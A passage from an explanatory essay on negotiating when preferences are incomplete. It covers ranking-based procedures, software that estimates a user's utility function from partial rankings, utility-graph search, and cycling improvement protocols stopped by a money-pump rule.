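Ana's table can illustrate such a loss if we again treat her two utility functions as two parties. The first ranks the packages X, Z, Y, and the second ranks them Y, Z, X. A procedure that uses only these rankings selects Z, which is worth 0.5 to each party. A coin flip between X and Y would be worth 0.55 to each, so the loss is small. Now suppose Z were worth only 0.15 to each. The rankings would be the same, so the procedure would still select Z, but each party would lose 0.4 compared with the coin flip.

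Rankings also make the result depend on how the parties list the deals. Suppose two colleagues are choosing a city for a retreat. One ranks Paris first, Rome second and Tokyo third, and the other ranks them in the opposite order. The compromise is Rome, which is in the top two of both rankings. If the colleague who prefers Paris replaces it with three Paris hotels, that colleague ranks all three above Rome. The other still ranks Tokyo and Rome first, followed by the best of the hotels. That hotel is now the only option in the top three of both rankings, so the retreat is in Paris. Counting places treats each step down a ranking as equal, so a party that writes the list can change the result by splitting one option into several.

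### Programs that estimate the missing preferences

A negotiating program can also use a partial ranking to estimate the user's utility function. In *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues designed a program that asks its user to rank a small sample of possible deals and to name the best deal of all. They assume that a deal's value is the sum of the values of its parts, with no interaction between them.

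The program treats the value of each part of a deal as an unknown number. If the user ranks one deal above another, the values of the first deal's parts must add up to at least as much as those of the second. The values in the best deal must add up to 1. Linear programming then finds values that fit the answers as closely as possible. If no values fit all the answers, the user has made a mistake or her preferences don't have the assumed form, and the program can show which answers conflict.

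The researchers tested this on a simulated energy cooperative, in which households negotiate how much electricity to trade in each of several periods, and of what type. The larger version had 7,203 possible deals. After seeing a ranking of about 50 of them, less than 1%, the program could put all the deals in almost exactly the right order.

To see whether the remaining errors mattered in a negotiation, researchers compared the program's offers over 180 rounds with the offers it would have made if it had known the user's utility function. The differences totaled 0.120 on a scale where the best deal is worth 1, or less than 0.001 per round. The differences for a cruder method, which awarded points to whatever appeared in highly ranked deals, totaled 2.564, or about 0.014 per round.

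This suggests that a bargainer may lose little from missing information when a simple utility function exists. But the simulated user had exactly the kind of function the program was looking for. The opponent never accepted an offer, so the test shows how closely the program's offers tracked the ideal ones, not what deals it would have made. More than one function also satisfies the conditions, including one that gives every deal a value of 1, so the results depend partly on which solution the software happens to return.

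The assumption that parts of a deal don't interact is often false. Ana might care about the length of her commute only if she has to make it five days a week. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) studies negotiations over many yes-or-no issues whose values depend on one another. With 100 issues there are about 10^30 possible deals, too many to check one by one.

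The mediator looks for a few issues that link otherwise separate groups of issues. For each way of fixing the linking issues, she can search each group on its own. If every issue has two options and one issue links a group of four to a group of three, she has to examine 2 × (16 + 8) = 48 combinations instead of 256.

Robu and Klein compare a mediator who can ask how much a combination is worth with one who can ask only which of two combinations is better. In simulated negotiations with 20 to 100 issues, the second mediator needed 4 to 5.5 times as many questions.

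With values, the mediator can find the deal with the highest total utility. Comparisons only let her rule out any deal that is worse for both parties than some other deal. She can't tell which of the remaining deals has the highest total, so she still needs a rule for choosing among them.

These results also apply only to software that can answer instantly, because the methods ask so many questions. In one of Robu and Klein's calculations, the faster search over 100 issues still takes about 335 million evaluations. The parties in such a negotiation have complete utility functions stored in a computer, and the only open question is how much of them they reveal.

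### When there is nothing to estimate

Suppose Ana uses a program like the one Tsimpoukis and colleagues built. She enters that every package is better than no deal, but leaves the comparisons among X, Y and Z blank. The program can't distinguish comparisons she hasn't made yet from comparisons she can't make. It fills in the blanks either way, and might return a function that ranks X first.

If one of Ana's columns is her true utility function and both are equally likely, this guess gives her 0.45 less utility on average than she would get if the true column were known. If she has a preference only where the columns agree, taking X leaves her no worse off by her own standards, because she prefers neither Y nor Z to it. Asking more questions would help her in the first case. In the second, her only reason to object would be that the software had settled a choice between pay and free time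 that she might have wanted to make herself.

A simulation that scores programs against a hidden utility function can measure only the first of these. To test the second, researchers would have to look for other signs of failure, such as deals the user likes less than another she could have had, or talks that never end.

Talks may never end. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, designed a procedure for parties who cannot compare some of the deals. In one example, a research group is choosing a standard computer, and someone's favourite operating system depends on the processor. The parties build up a contract one issue at a time, without seeing each other's proposals. Once every party has proposed the same partial contract, they extend it to the next issue. When they have a complete contract, they look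 for changes that would improve it.

Li and colleagues count a change as an improvement if at least one party prefers the new deal and nobody prefers the old one. They call a deal optimal if no such change is available. This works well when every party can rank all the deals, but when a party can't rank some of them, there may be no optimal deal.

Suppose Ana prefers A to B and C to D, her employer prefers B to C and D to A, and neither has any other preferences among the four deals. If they start at B, moving to A is better for Ana, and her employer doesn't mind. Moving from A to D is then better for the employer, from D to C is better for Ana, and from C back to B is better for the employer. They could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

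Thornley's policy against money pumps would stop them, because under it nobody accepts a deal worse than one they have already given up. If they start from B, they move to A and then to D, and the employer refuses C because it gave up B, which it prefers to C. If they start from C, they move to B and then to A, and Ana refuses D because she gave up C, which she prefers to D. The talks end after two changes in both cases, but the final deal depends on the starting one.
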